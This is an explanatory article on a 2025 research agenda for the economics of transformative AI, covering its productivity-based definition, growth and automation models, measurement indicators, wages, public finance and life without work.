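# Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda for the economics of transformative AI

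## The paper and its definition of transformative AI

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) is a paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal about what their profession should study if artificial intelligence changes the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, issued it as Working Paper 34256 in September 2025. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, carried a ten-page version in 2026 (volume 69, issue 11). The paper raises questions more than it reports findings. It defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effect on productivity, names nine "Grand Challenges", and lists problems for economists to work on under each one.

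Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, studied financial crises until he turned to AI in 2015. Agrawal teaches at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management and wrote *Prediction Machines*, a book on the economics of AI. All three have ties to the industry. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Korinek heads research on transformative AI at the developer Anthropic. Disclosure statements at NBER list Agrawal's board seats and technology shares, and include companies among the funders of Brynjolfsson's lab. Such ties have become common. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, counted three leading professors whom Google and Anthropic had hired since May, and reported that some observers worry corporate backing distorts how researchers work.

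### From workshop to journal

The text goes back to a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024, whose participants the authors thank for their suggestions. In November of that year the Stanford lab posted a 22-page draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with 16 questions and a long section on methods, from growth theory to simulated economies of AI agents. The later working paper has 21 questions. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces all 21 in English in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*, so the two lists are easy to compare.

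The main structural change is that the working paper treats the transition from today's economy to a transformed one as a challenge of its own, with two questions. In the 2024 draft, the authors announced nine areas but listed only eight, and treated the transition as a dimension that cuts across all of them. "Geopolitics" also became "geoeconomics", which means a country's use of trade, investment, sanctions and other economic tools to influence other countries. The new label suits economists better, but the question under it kept its wording and still covers global security. Other edits are more cautious, and several questions about what TAI will do became questions about what it can or could do. The draft asked whether TAI will worsen inequality, while the working paper allows for the possibility that TAI reduces it.

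The nine challenges, with one question for each in plain words, are:

1. **Economic growth:** what would hold growth back if machines could do most thinking?
2. **Invention, discovery and innovation:** which fields of research would speed up most?
3. **Income distribution:** would gaps in income and wealth widen or narrow?
4. **Concentration of decision-making and power:** could a few companies or countries end up with most of the economic power?
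5. **Geoeconomics:** how would relations between states change?
6. **Information, communication and knowledge:** would TAI do more to spread truth or misinformation?
7. **AI safety and alignment:** how should society weigh the economic gains against the risk of catastrophe? (Alignment means keeping the behavior of AI systems in line with human values and intentions.)
8. **Meaning and well-being:** how would people keep a sense of worth if they no longer had to work?
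9. **Transition dynamics:** what can reduce the cost of adjustment when the technology moves faster than the skills, firms and laws around it?

The nine topics overlap. Bottlenecks come up under growth, innovation, income and the transition in the passages that Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer, quotes in a blog post about the paper. A bottleneck is an input or task that stays scarce and so limits output however cheap the others become. If AI made drug design almost free, for example, clinical trials could still limit how quickly new medicines reach patients, and the people and firms that run them could collect much of the gain.

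### A definition by productivity

By the authors' definition, AI is transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average for a sustained period. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Nobody can observe it directly. Economists measure how fast output grows, subtract the part that added labor and capital explain, and attribute what remains to TFP. The standard formula for this growth accounting is

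g_Y = g_A + a·g_K + (1−a)·g_L

Here g_Y is the growth rate of output, g_A that of TFP, g_K that of capital and g_L that of labor. The weight a is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so 1−a is the share that goes to workers.

Suppose a is 0.4, capital grows by 2.5% a year and hours worked grow by 0.5%. Capital then contributes 1 percentage point to growth and labor 0.3 points. If output grows by 2.3%, the remaining 1 point is TFP growth. If that 1% is also the historical average, the threshold for TAI is TFP growth of 3% to 5%, and output would grow by 4.3% to 6.3% if capital and labor kept growing at the same rates. Capital would probably grow faster, because a richer economy invests more. Once capital grows as fast as output, the formula gives output growth of g_A/(1−a) + g_L, or about 5.5% to 8.8% a year. TFP itself would double every 14 to 23 years instead of every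 70.

That threshold is high compared with ordinary forecasts. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* surveys earlier estimates, including one by Briggs and Kodnani (2023) that AI would add roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Martin Baily reached a comparable figure the same year. In the example economy, 1.5 extra points of labor productivity growth correspond to about 0.9 points of TFP growth once capital has caught up. This would nearly double TFP growth, from 1% to 1.9%, but still leave it well short of transformative.

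The definition is imprecise. Its minimum of "three to five times" is a range, so an economy with TFP growth of 4% could count or fail to count. The choice of baseline matters as much. American TFP grew faster in the decades after the Second World War than it has since, and a historical average of 2% would raise the threshold to between 6% and 10%. Requiring the rise to last excludes the jump in TFP that often occurs for a year or so when an economy comes out of a recession. But economists could then confirm the arrival of TAI only some years later, and they would also have to show that AI had caused the acceleration.

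What the authors gain in exchange is freedom from any view about how the machines work. They distinguish three channels through which AI could raise productivity, which Wladawsky-Berger sets out:

- **New ideas.** AI changes how people make discoveries and inventions. A better battery chemistry, say, lets the same workers and factories produce more, and statisticians record the difference as TFP.
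- **Reorganized production.** Firms, markets and institutions take new forms. Electric motors offer an older parallel: factories gained most from them after managers had rearranged the shop floor, not when they simply swapped out the steam engine.
- **Replaced or augmented inputs.** AI takes over human work or makes it more effective, and so makes cognitive labor abundant relative to everything else.

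The last of these fits the formula least well, because the national accounts may count a data center that does the work of ten thousand clerks as added capital, leaving measured TFP largely unchanged.

### Other ways to draw the line

The term is older than the paper. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers adopted the term because it did not require AI to resemble people to be important. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says the term allows for systems that change society without human-level cognitive abilities, and economists have kept that feature.

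Karnofsky's test and the productivity test can still give different answers. One of his examples, quoted on the LessWrong page *Transformative AI*, is surveillance or autonomous weapons advanced enough to drive such a transition. A government that used AI to make its rule unshakeable might change history without raising TFP, and might well lower it. That AI would be transformative for Karnofsky but not for Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, even though their fourth and fifth challenges concern political power and rivalry between states. Their test uses a number that economists can estimate, but it leaves out some of the outcomes the three worry about.

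Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, studied the more extreme case of "explosive" growth, in which output rises by at least 30% a year, about ten times the average rate of the industrial era. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in size every 2.6 years. For the example economy above to grow that fast, with capital growing at the same rate, its TFP would have to rise by nearly 18% a year. An economy could therefore be well above the research agenda's threshold and still far below Davidson's.

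In the 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal had not yet settled on a threshold. They discussed Karnofsky's definition and the 30% figure alongside several others, and suggested that a set of indicators would be more informative than a sharp cutoff on any one of them. Many of the definitions measured capability, as do most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The investor Vinod Khosla's version was AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. The three economists objected that the set of tasks people do changes as machines take some of them over. By Khosla's measure, humanity has probably already automated more than 80% of the work people did in 1800, and did so without AGI.

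An AI system's capability does not by itself determine its economic effect. Machines that match experts at every desk job would leave TFP growth at 1% if firms could not put them to use. A system with obvious gaps might triple that growth if the gaps lay in tasks that matter little. Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg at Google DeepMind have tried to combine definitions based on capability with those based on economic effect. Their paper *The Economics of Intelligence* defines thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by how each level of capability transforms the economy, and it distinguishes competence at individual skills from the ability of AI agents to coordinate with one another.

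### Whether to assume it

In September 2025, the same month as the working paper, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek brought economists together at Stanford for an NBER workshop on the economics of transformative AI, held on the 18th and 19th. According to their introduction to the resulting volume, Brynjolfsson opened by asking the contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that very powerful AI exists. He based this scenario on what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center." It would consist of millions of systems that equal or surpass the brightest people in almost every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster.

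This assumption concerns what machines can do, so it is weaker than the paper's definition. A contributor could accept it and still doubt that the growth in the definition would follow. Benjamin Jones comes close to that position in his chapter on innovation, where he argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would constrain research even with unlimited machine intelligence.

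The editors justify assuming so much on the grounds that the scenario has a "non-zero probability" and very large consequences. Korinek makes the same case in an NBER article, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, where he accepts that both enthusiasts and critics face profound uncertainty. Taken literally, this argument would justify studying almost any disaster or miracle, since nearly all have a probability above zero, and economists cannot study them all. The argument needs two further premises, that the probability is more than tiny and that early research will still be useful when the time comes. The second is easier to defend. Governments can use a model of what happens to wages if machines can do all cognitive work to decide what to watch for, even if machines never reach that point.

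People still disagree about how likely transformative AI is and how soon it might arrive. Amodei expected it by 2027 or earlier, according to Korinek's article. At the time of the 2024 draft, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for a general AI system that could also do physical tasks was 2032, down from 2062 in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, answered 2047. The milestones differ, so the dates aren't exactly comparable, but wording alone can't explain a gap of two decades. Even the later dates fall within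 the working lives of today's graduate students, which is arguably soon enough to justify a research agenda.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a different point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on capability. If they are right, a conference that starts with the geniuses already in the data center leaves the slow part of the process unexplained. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal would not be surprised by this, since their ninth challenge includes a question about the mismatch in speed between TAI and the things it needs around it. The disagreement is over emphasis, but it affects what to research first. Someone who accepts Kapoor and his colleagues' view would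 study hospitals, courts and procurement offices before models of explosive growth.

The statistics do not yet settle the matter. "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet," Korinek told Cole in September 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's account predicts such a lag. Imas is also struck by how little the broader economy has changed, but he attributes this partly to the technology. He thinks a single AI agent working alone is the wrong thing to look at, and that larger effects will come when agents cooperate well. If he is right, better models would close much of the gap, whereas Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's account implies that most of it would remain.

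### Who has taken it up

The largest project connected with the agenda is a conference volume of sixteen studies, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI* and edited by the agenda's three authors. It covers theory, markets, labor, information and policy, although NBER's rules bar its contributors from recommending policies. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft support the NBER initiative behind it. In their introduction, Agrawal and colleagues refer readers to the agenda for questions the chapters leave open. Innovation, labor and information each have more than one study, but no chapter is mainly about geoeconomics. The closest is Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton's chapter on what happens to countries that import AI from a monopolist.

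Much of the other institutional activity is also connected to Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia in August 2025, according to a Richmond Fed interview with him. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has a research program on the same subject. All three economists were among the five editors of the second volume of the Digitalist Papers, a December 2025 collection of 21 essays on the economics of TAI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

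The agenda has had less uptake outside that circle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the working paper. A guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, suggests some of the paper's open questions to economists looking for a topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Pascual Restrepo's chapter on work and growth from the volume.

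Few named writers have criticized the paper itself. Wladawsky-Berger summarizes it and himaginary translates it, but neither argues with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's objection is part of a wider debate about the pace of AI's effects. The lack of criticism may be partly because a list of questions contains little to refute. The productivity threshold is easier to dispute because it is a specific number.

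## Growth, innovation and how to measure them

Five of the working paper's 21 questions are about economic growth and two are about innovation. In the 2024 draft, which covers these questions in more detail, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask how economists could spot an AI-driven growth explosion early and which bottlenecks would hold it back. Energy, computing power or raw materials might replace workers as the scarce input. They also ask what would happen to human capital, the skills and knowledge people acquire through education and work, since some of it could quickly lose its value.

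On innovation, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal ask how much of discovery machines can take over, and they separate forming hypotheses from testing them. They also ask how research would be organized. Universities train and promote people within disciplines, partly because nobody can master several. An AI system that knew many fields might find connections that specialists miss, and the divisions between disciplines might matter less. Cheap expertise could also let small firms and individuals do research that only well-funded laboratories can afford.

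The answers depend heavily on how easily one input can replace another in production, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Two simple models show what happens when this elasticity is at or near its extremes.

### Perfect substitutes and weak links

Suppose machines can do everything that workers do. Output then depends on capital alone:

Y = AK

Output is AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of it produces in a year. If people save and invest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock changes by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, sA − δ, and output grows at the same rate. With A at 0.5, s at 0.3 and δ at 0.05, the economy grows by 10% a year for as long as those numbers hold. An ordinary economy slows down as it accumulates machines because each new one has fewer workers to run it, but the machines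 in this model need no workers, so growth doesn't slow.

This boom would not meet the agenda's productivity threshold. Workers earn nothing, so capital's share of income is 1 and the growth-accounting formula reduces to g_Y = g_A + g_K. Output and capital both grow by 10%, so growth in total factor productivity (TFP), g_A, is zero.

The problem remains even if the machines improve. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), consider the case where A rises at a rate g, and output growth becomes g + sA − δ. If g is 1%, the example economy grows by 11% at the start and by 26% seventy years later, yet TFP growth stays at 1% throughout. The switch from workers to machines also need not cause a jump in TFP. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), point out that when automation is continuous,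 firms hand a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. A second threshold, for output growth, would catch such a boom.

Now suppose instead that tasks are poor substitutes. Take two of them, with output equal to their harmonic mean:

Y = (½x₁⁻¹ + ½x₂⁻¹)⁻¹

Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes x₁ ten times larger, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. If AI makes x₁ infinite, output rises only to 2. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, output would be their ordinary average, and the tenfold improvement would raise it to 5.5. The gain is even smaller when the improved task is a small part of the economy. If x₁ has a weight of 2% instead of one half, an infinite amount of it raises output by only about 2%. Economists call the tasks that don't improve "weak links" because they limit total output.

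### When machines do the research

Automating research could be more powerful than automating production, because ideas can help produce further ideas. Let A now stand for the stock of ideas, and suppose machines do all the work of finding new ones. The simplest equation that Aghion and colleagues study is

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where φ measures whether existing ideas make the next ones easier or harder to find. If φ is positive, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is 1/(φg₀) years away, g₀ being the growth rate at the start. With g₀ at 2% and φ at 0.5, it is a century off, so even a mathematical singularity need not be sudden. If φ is negative, growth slows down although no human is involved.

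The evidence Aghion and colleagues cite suggests that innovation has been getting harder on average, which points to a low φ. Part of the reason may be that researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier, a problem an AI system might not have. But if the easy discoveries are running out, a more capable researcher doesn't create more of them. The laws of physics also impose limits. Thermodynamics, for example, caps the efficiency of a power station however clever its designer. And if each invention displaces the previous one almost at once, nobody profits from inventing, and firms may stop paying for whatever human research is still necessary.

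Automating research does not lead to explosive growth if people still have to do some of the tasks and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Automation still helps, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, quantifies this for a laboratory with a fixed budget. He assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labor inputs, and that output is a harmonic mean of the tasks. If the machines become infinitely good at whatever they do, the speed-up is (⅔r)⁻², where r is the share of today's human tasks that people continue to do.

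| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In this model, the share of tasks AI takes over matters much more than how good it is at them. Amodei's country of geniuses would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to speed research up tenfold, the level Jones takes as transformative. At 60%, machines a hundred times as productive as today's would be enough, and at 80%, ten times as productive. To reach the agenda's lower threshold of three to five times, AI of unlimited quality would have to take over between 13% and 33%. All these figures are generous, since they rest on the assumption that every microscope and particle accelerator becomes infinitely productive along with the software. If AI accounts for only half of the non-labor tasks and takes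 over none of the human ones, the 2.25 in the table falls to 1.44.

Jones cites some evidence for the harmonic mean. His study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a typical value close to it. However, the study measured how different people's contributions combine, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also expects large differences between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend on experiments. He warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow fields will hold back the whole economy even if others advance quickly, just as slow tasks hold back a laboratory.

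In *Genius on Demand*, their chapter of the NBER volume, Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb ask what human researchers would do if AI could create new knowledge as well as apply existing knowledge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* summarizes their result as AI displacing routine knowledge workers and pushing human experts toward the questions furthest from anything already known. This at least partly answers the agenda's question about human capital, since it implies that expertise keeps its value longest where the least is known.

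In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that growth will instead be limited by people's capacity to check what machines have done. The cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. They consider having one AI system check another a poor solution, because the two are likely to miss the same errors. Output that nobody has checked still enters the statistics, so an economy could report rapid growth while much of what it produced was worthless. This is the opposite of the error in the Y = AK example.

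### The argument over explosive growth

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth models whose predictions range from a modest acceleration to infinite output in finite time. Jones and Tonetti try to narrow this range using historical data. They break down American growth since 1950 by task and find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. Growth came mainly from moving tasks from workers to machines. If the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87% less by 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks firms automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic".

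They then run the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. In both versions, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but this feedback is slow because people keep doing some essential tasks until late in the process.

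Past gains in computing power suggest that AI may take time to raise growth. In an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The evidence from research is similar. Most growth models predict that more researchers bring more growth, but Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that the economy has already added many researchers and that new ideas still face barriers to implementation.

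Optimists reply that these comparisons assume the weak links will stay weak. Computers became vastly better at arithmetic, which machines already did, but people still had to decide what to calculate. AI may take over those decisions too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to arrive sooner, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Simulations by the research group Epoch AI tend to support the optimists. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that its GATE model produces surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

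The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, holds that growth will accelerate once machines do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks, which is close to what the optimists say. They disagree about when that will happen, and a model calibrated on the past seventy years is little help in predicting the date if AI breaks with the pattern of those years. The lowest estimates have the same limitation. Daron Acemoglu puts the total gain in TFP at no more than 0.66% over ten years, but he counts mainly tasks that AI is already on course to automate.

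Growth can pass the agenda's threshold without being explosive. In the example economy used earlier, the threshold was output growth of about 5.5% to 8.8% a year. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario is well above that by 2040, while their cautious one is still well below it in 2075. Rinehart (2024) takes this middle position in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*. Small accelerations also add up. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising TFP growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times as well off after 150 years.

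### Theorems and output per hour

Mathematics is an early test of what happens when AI can do much of the thinking in a field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a full year, so the annualized rate was sixteen times as high. The year's best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

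Benjamin Jones's model predicts this for a field that consists almost entirely of thought, although his speed-ups are per dollar and the count excludes the cost of computing. Catalini, Hui and Wu's verification bottleneck was also weak here, because a computer can check proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No such checker exists for a new drug or a legal strategy. The wave of proofs is therefore strong evidence about machine reasoning, but not about laboratories, hospitals or construction sites.

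American productivity figures show no comparable break. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). Output per hour rises with TFP and with capital per hour, and businesses have been investing heavily, so TFP growth must have been below 2.1%. The agenda's threshold starts at 3%, given historical average TFP growth of 1%.

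The figure doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because a single year's productivity growth moves with the business cycle and nobody knows what it would have been without AI. Brynjolfsson has also long argued that measured productivity follows a "J-curve" after a major invention, because firms spend years reorganizing and retraining before the gains appear. He bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Average growth of 2.1% would win him the bet but would still be well below the growth expected from transformative AI.

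### Seven groups of indicators

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort the indicators in their 2024 draft into seven groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | computing power, energy, pay of AI and robotics staff |
| Technology | test scores of AI systems, robot dexterity, how easily machines replace workers |
| Production | TFP, output growth, wages and employment |
| Financial markets | share prices, electricity prices, long-term interest rates |
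| Industry structure | new industries, bankruptcies, market concentration |
| Income distribution | labor's share of income, inequality |
| International | export and import prices, income gaps between countries |

The groups differ in how early they would give warning. Share prices and interest rates can move on expectations alone, years before output changes, but expectations can be wrong. Test scores also come early, but bottlenecks can make them misleading. Benjamin Jones notes that benchmarks usually report the average share of correct answers, whereas many research projects fail if any one step fails. A system that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time scores 90% on the test but completes the whole project about 35% of the time.

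The draft's discussion of signs of explosive growth in economic data starts from William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Nordhaus looked for evidence that computing was replacing labor well enough to set off such growth soon. If it were, the share of national income going to the owners of capital should be growing. He largely did not find such signs.

Capital's share is an imperfect signal, though. Aghion and colleagues show that automation raises it while the falling price of machine-made goods lowers it. In one of their simulations, the two effects cancel out for 150 years while growth keeps accelerating. This requires a finely balanced pace of automation, but it means that a steady capital share doesn't rule out a coming growth explosion. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal suggest directly estimating how easily capital replaces labor at each stage of the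 supply chain for AI and robots. They cite a 2023 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that capital's share was rising within AI research. A growth explosion might show up there long before it appeared in the national accounts.

The draft proposes to bring such data together in a public "economic transformation dashboard", which would feed them into several growth models and keep the forecasts up to date. Epoch AI already provides parts of this, with a public hub of benchmark results and GATE, which simulates the growth that automation could bring. The dashboard would also tie forecasts to a regularly updated set of economic indicators. A comparison between industries like the one by the Economic Innovation Group (2026) would be a useful addition. It plots the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth against the sector's use of AI, which is highest in information,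 finance and professional services.

### What GDP leaves out

A dashboard would still have the flaws of the statistics behind it. GDP adds up goods and services at their prices, so something with a price of zero, like most of the new theorems, often counts for nothing. If a free AI system gave people the legal advice they used to buy for $200, GDP would fall by $200 even though they had lost nothing. Measured productivity would fall too, because its numerator is output. AI is likely to push many prices toward zero, and the closer they get, the less of AI's benefit a threshold based on TFP would capture.

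Brynjolfsson has worked on large online choice experiments to value goods that have no price. Researchers offer thousands of people different sums to give up a service for a month and record who accepts. If few people accept $5, half accept $20 and nearly all accept $100, the answers form a demand curve for the service, and the median user values it at $20 a month. Repeating the experiment each year would show whether the benefit was growing.

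The method measures what people gain as consumers, so its results complement GDP but cannot simply be added to it. It works best for services that people can imagine doing without. Someone might ask for $20 to give up a chatbot while colleagues keep theirs, but far less if everyone had to stop at once. When a technology spreads through a whole economy, the value to one person of keeping it may be a poor measure of its value to society.

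## Income, work and the transition

Most people live on what they earn from work, so faster growth would reach them mainly through the labor market. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the working paper's challenge on income distribution covers whether TAI would displace most workers or raise demand for them in some fields, and how much the answer depends on policy. The challenges on well-being and the transition cover what people would do without jobs and how they would get through the years when jobs were disappearing.

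### What a machine's cost does to a wage

If a machine can do a bookkeeper's job for $6 an hour, no firm will keep paying her $30. She can accept $6 or look for work that machines can't yet do. If the machine's cost falls to $3 the next year, so does the most she can ask for the old job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as simple economics in their 2024 draft, but it holds only if the machine can do the whole job and firms can get as many machines as they want. While data centers are scarce, machine time stays expensive, which keeps her wage higher.

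*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the argument to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council that year, assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute grows without limit. A person's work is then worth as much as the compute needed to replace it. If a machine needs ten units of compute to match what a person does, that person adds as much to output as ten more units would, so competing employers will pay her what those units are worth.

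Let H be all human work, measured in units of compute, and Q the compute that machines supply. When machines do some of every kind of work, output is

Y = A(H + Q)

where A is the output from one unit. Workers earn AH, so labor's share of income is H/(H+Q). With H at 100 and Q also at 100, output is 200A and workers receive 50% of it. With Q at 9,900, output is 10,000A and they receive 1%. Their earnings are 100A in both cases. Pay has not fallen, but it has stopped rising with the economy.

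Some work might remain exclusively human. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests crafts and hospitality as examples. Such work doesn't keep the labor share from falling, because firms leave it to people only while people cost less than the compute needed to do it. H/(H+Q) is then an upper bound on the labor share.

The limit is a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. With 3.5 billion workers, the world's computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 35,000 to 3.5 million before Q equaled H. If it doubled every year, that would take 15 to 22 years. It would take less time if software needed less computation than a brain to do the same job.

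### Whether workers lose

Total wages are output multiplied by the labor share, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that they could rise or fall. If output triples while the share halves, total wages rise by 50%. If output grows by only half and the share still halves, they fall by 25%. What workers can buy also depends on prices. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that efficient machines have made internet search practically free, but not housing or haircuts. A worker on a lower wage might therefore afford far more legal advice but a smaller apartment.

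Restrepo goes further and argues that workers as a group cannot earn less than they would in an economy without AI. Suppose 1% of them set up a zone where everyone worked in the old way. Under constant returns to scale, where a small economy is as productive per head as a large one, they would produce what they used to earn. If that were more than their current wages, moving them there would raise total output. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so their current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. The proof covers total wages, so particular workers can still lose. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for land or energy.

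In *Discussion*, a reply printed in the volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that the proof compares full automation with none. Today's economy is somewhere in between, so moving from here to full automation could still lower wages. They cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would still be paid what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

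Their other objections concern the labor share. Rare earth minerals could limit growth however much compute there is, and people may want some things, such as sport, only from other people. Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, as with an AI therapist that is available at any hour and never tires. This is more persuasive for therapy than for sport. If people spend a constant fraction of their growing incomes on human performers, the labor share will not fall to zero.

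Thompson and his co-authors also question whether compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. This objection affects the timing of the transition more than its outcome, unless growth in compute stops altogether.

### Paying for government without wages

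A falling labor share is a problem for governments even if nobody's pay falls. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when labor's share is 60%. When the share is 10%, the same tax raises 3%, and even a 100% tax would raise only 10%.

Korinek and Lee Lockwood, also of the University of Virginia, consider the alternatives in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, their chapter of the NBER volume. At first, governments could tax what people spend instead of what they earn. That would stop working if autonomous AI systems came to use most of the economy's output, for instance to build more data centers. Governments would then have to tax those systems. A high tax would raise more money now but slow the systems' growth and leave less to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a renewable resource, where the best rate depends on how much people care about the future. A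 tax on spending also has the measurement problem described earlier, since a free service yields no revenue.

In a separate essay for the Digitalist Papers, the two argue for preserving governments' ability to raise money, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. On the spending side, the 2024 draft points out that pensions, health coverage and unemployment insurance are all designed around work as the normal source of income. Restrepo mentions two replacements: a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing out the returns. Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels propose universal basic capital, which would give everyone an ownership stake. A later government may find a stake harder to take away than a monthly payment.

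### Life without a job

John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that humanity would solve its "economic problem" and then have to learn how to live without it. Under the heading of meaning and well-being, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that retirees often become happier, while people who lose their jobs against their will tend to become less happy. Neither group works, so not working cannot by itself explain how their happiness changes. The researchers suggest looking at financial security, social expectations and whether people chose to stop.

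Some evidence suggests that people are unhappy without a job because society expects them to work. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed Germans into retirement. They became more satisfied with life, although little changed in their daily routine except that they could now call themselves retired. This offers some hope for a society in which few people have jobs, because being without one would be normal. It is weaker evidence about young people, who would have no career to look back on.

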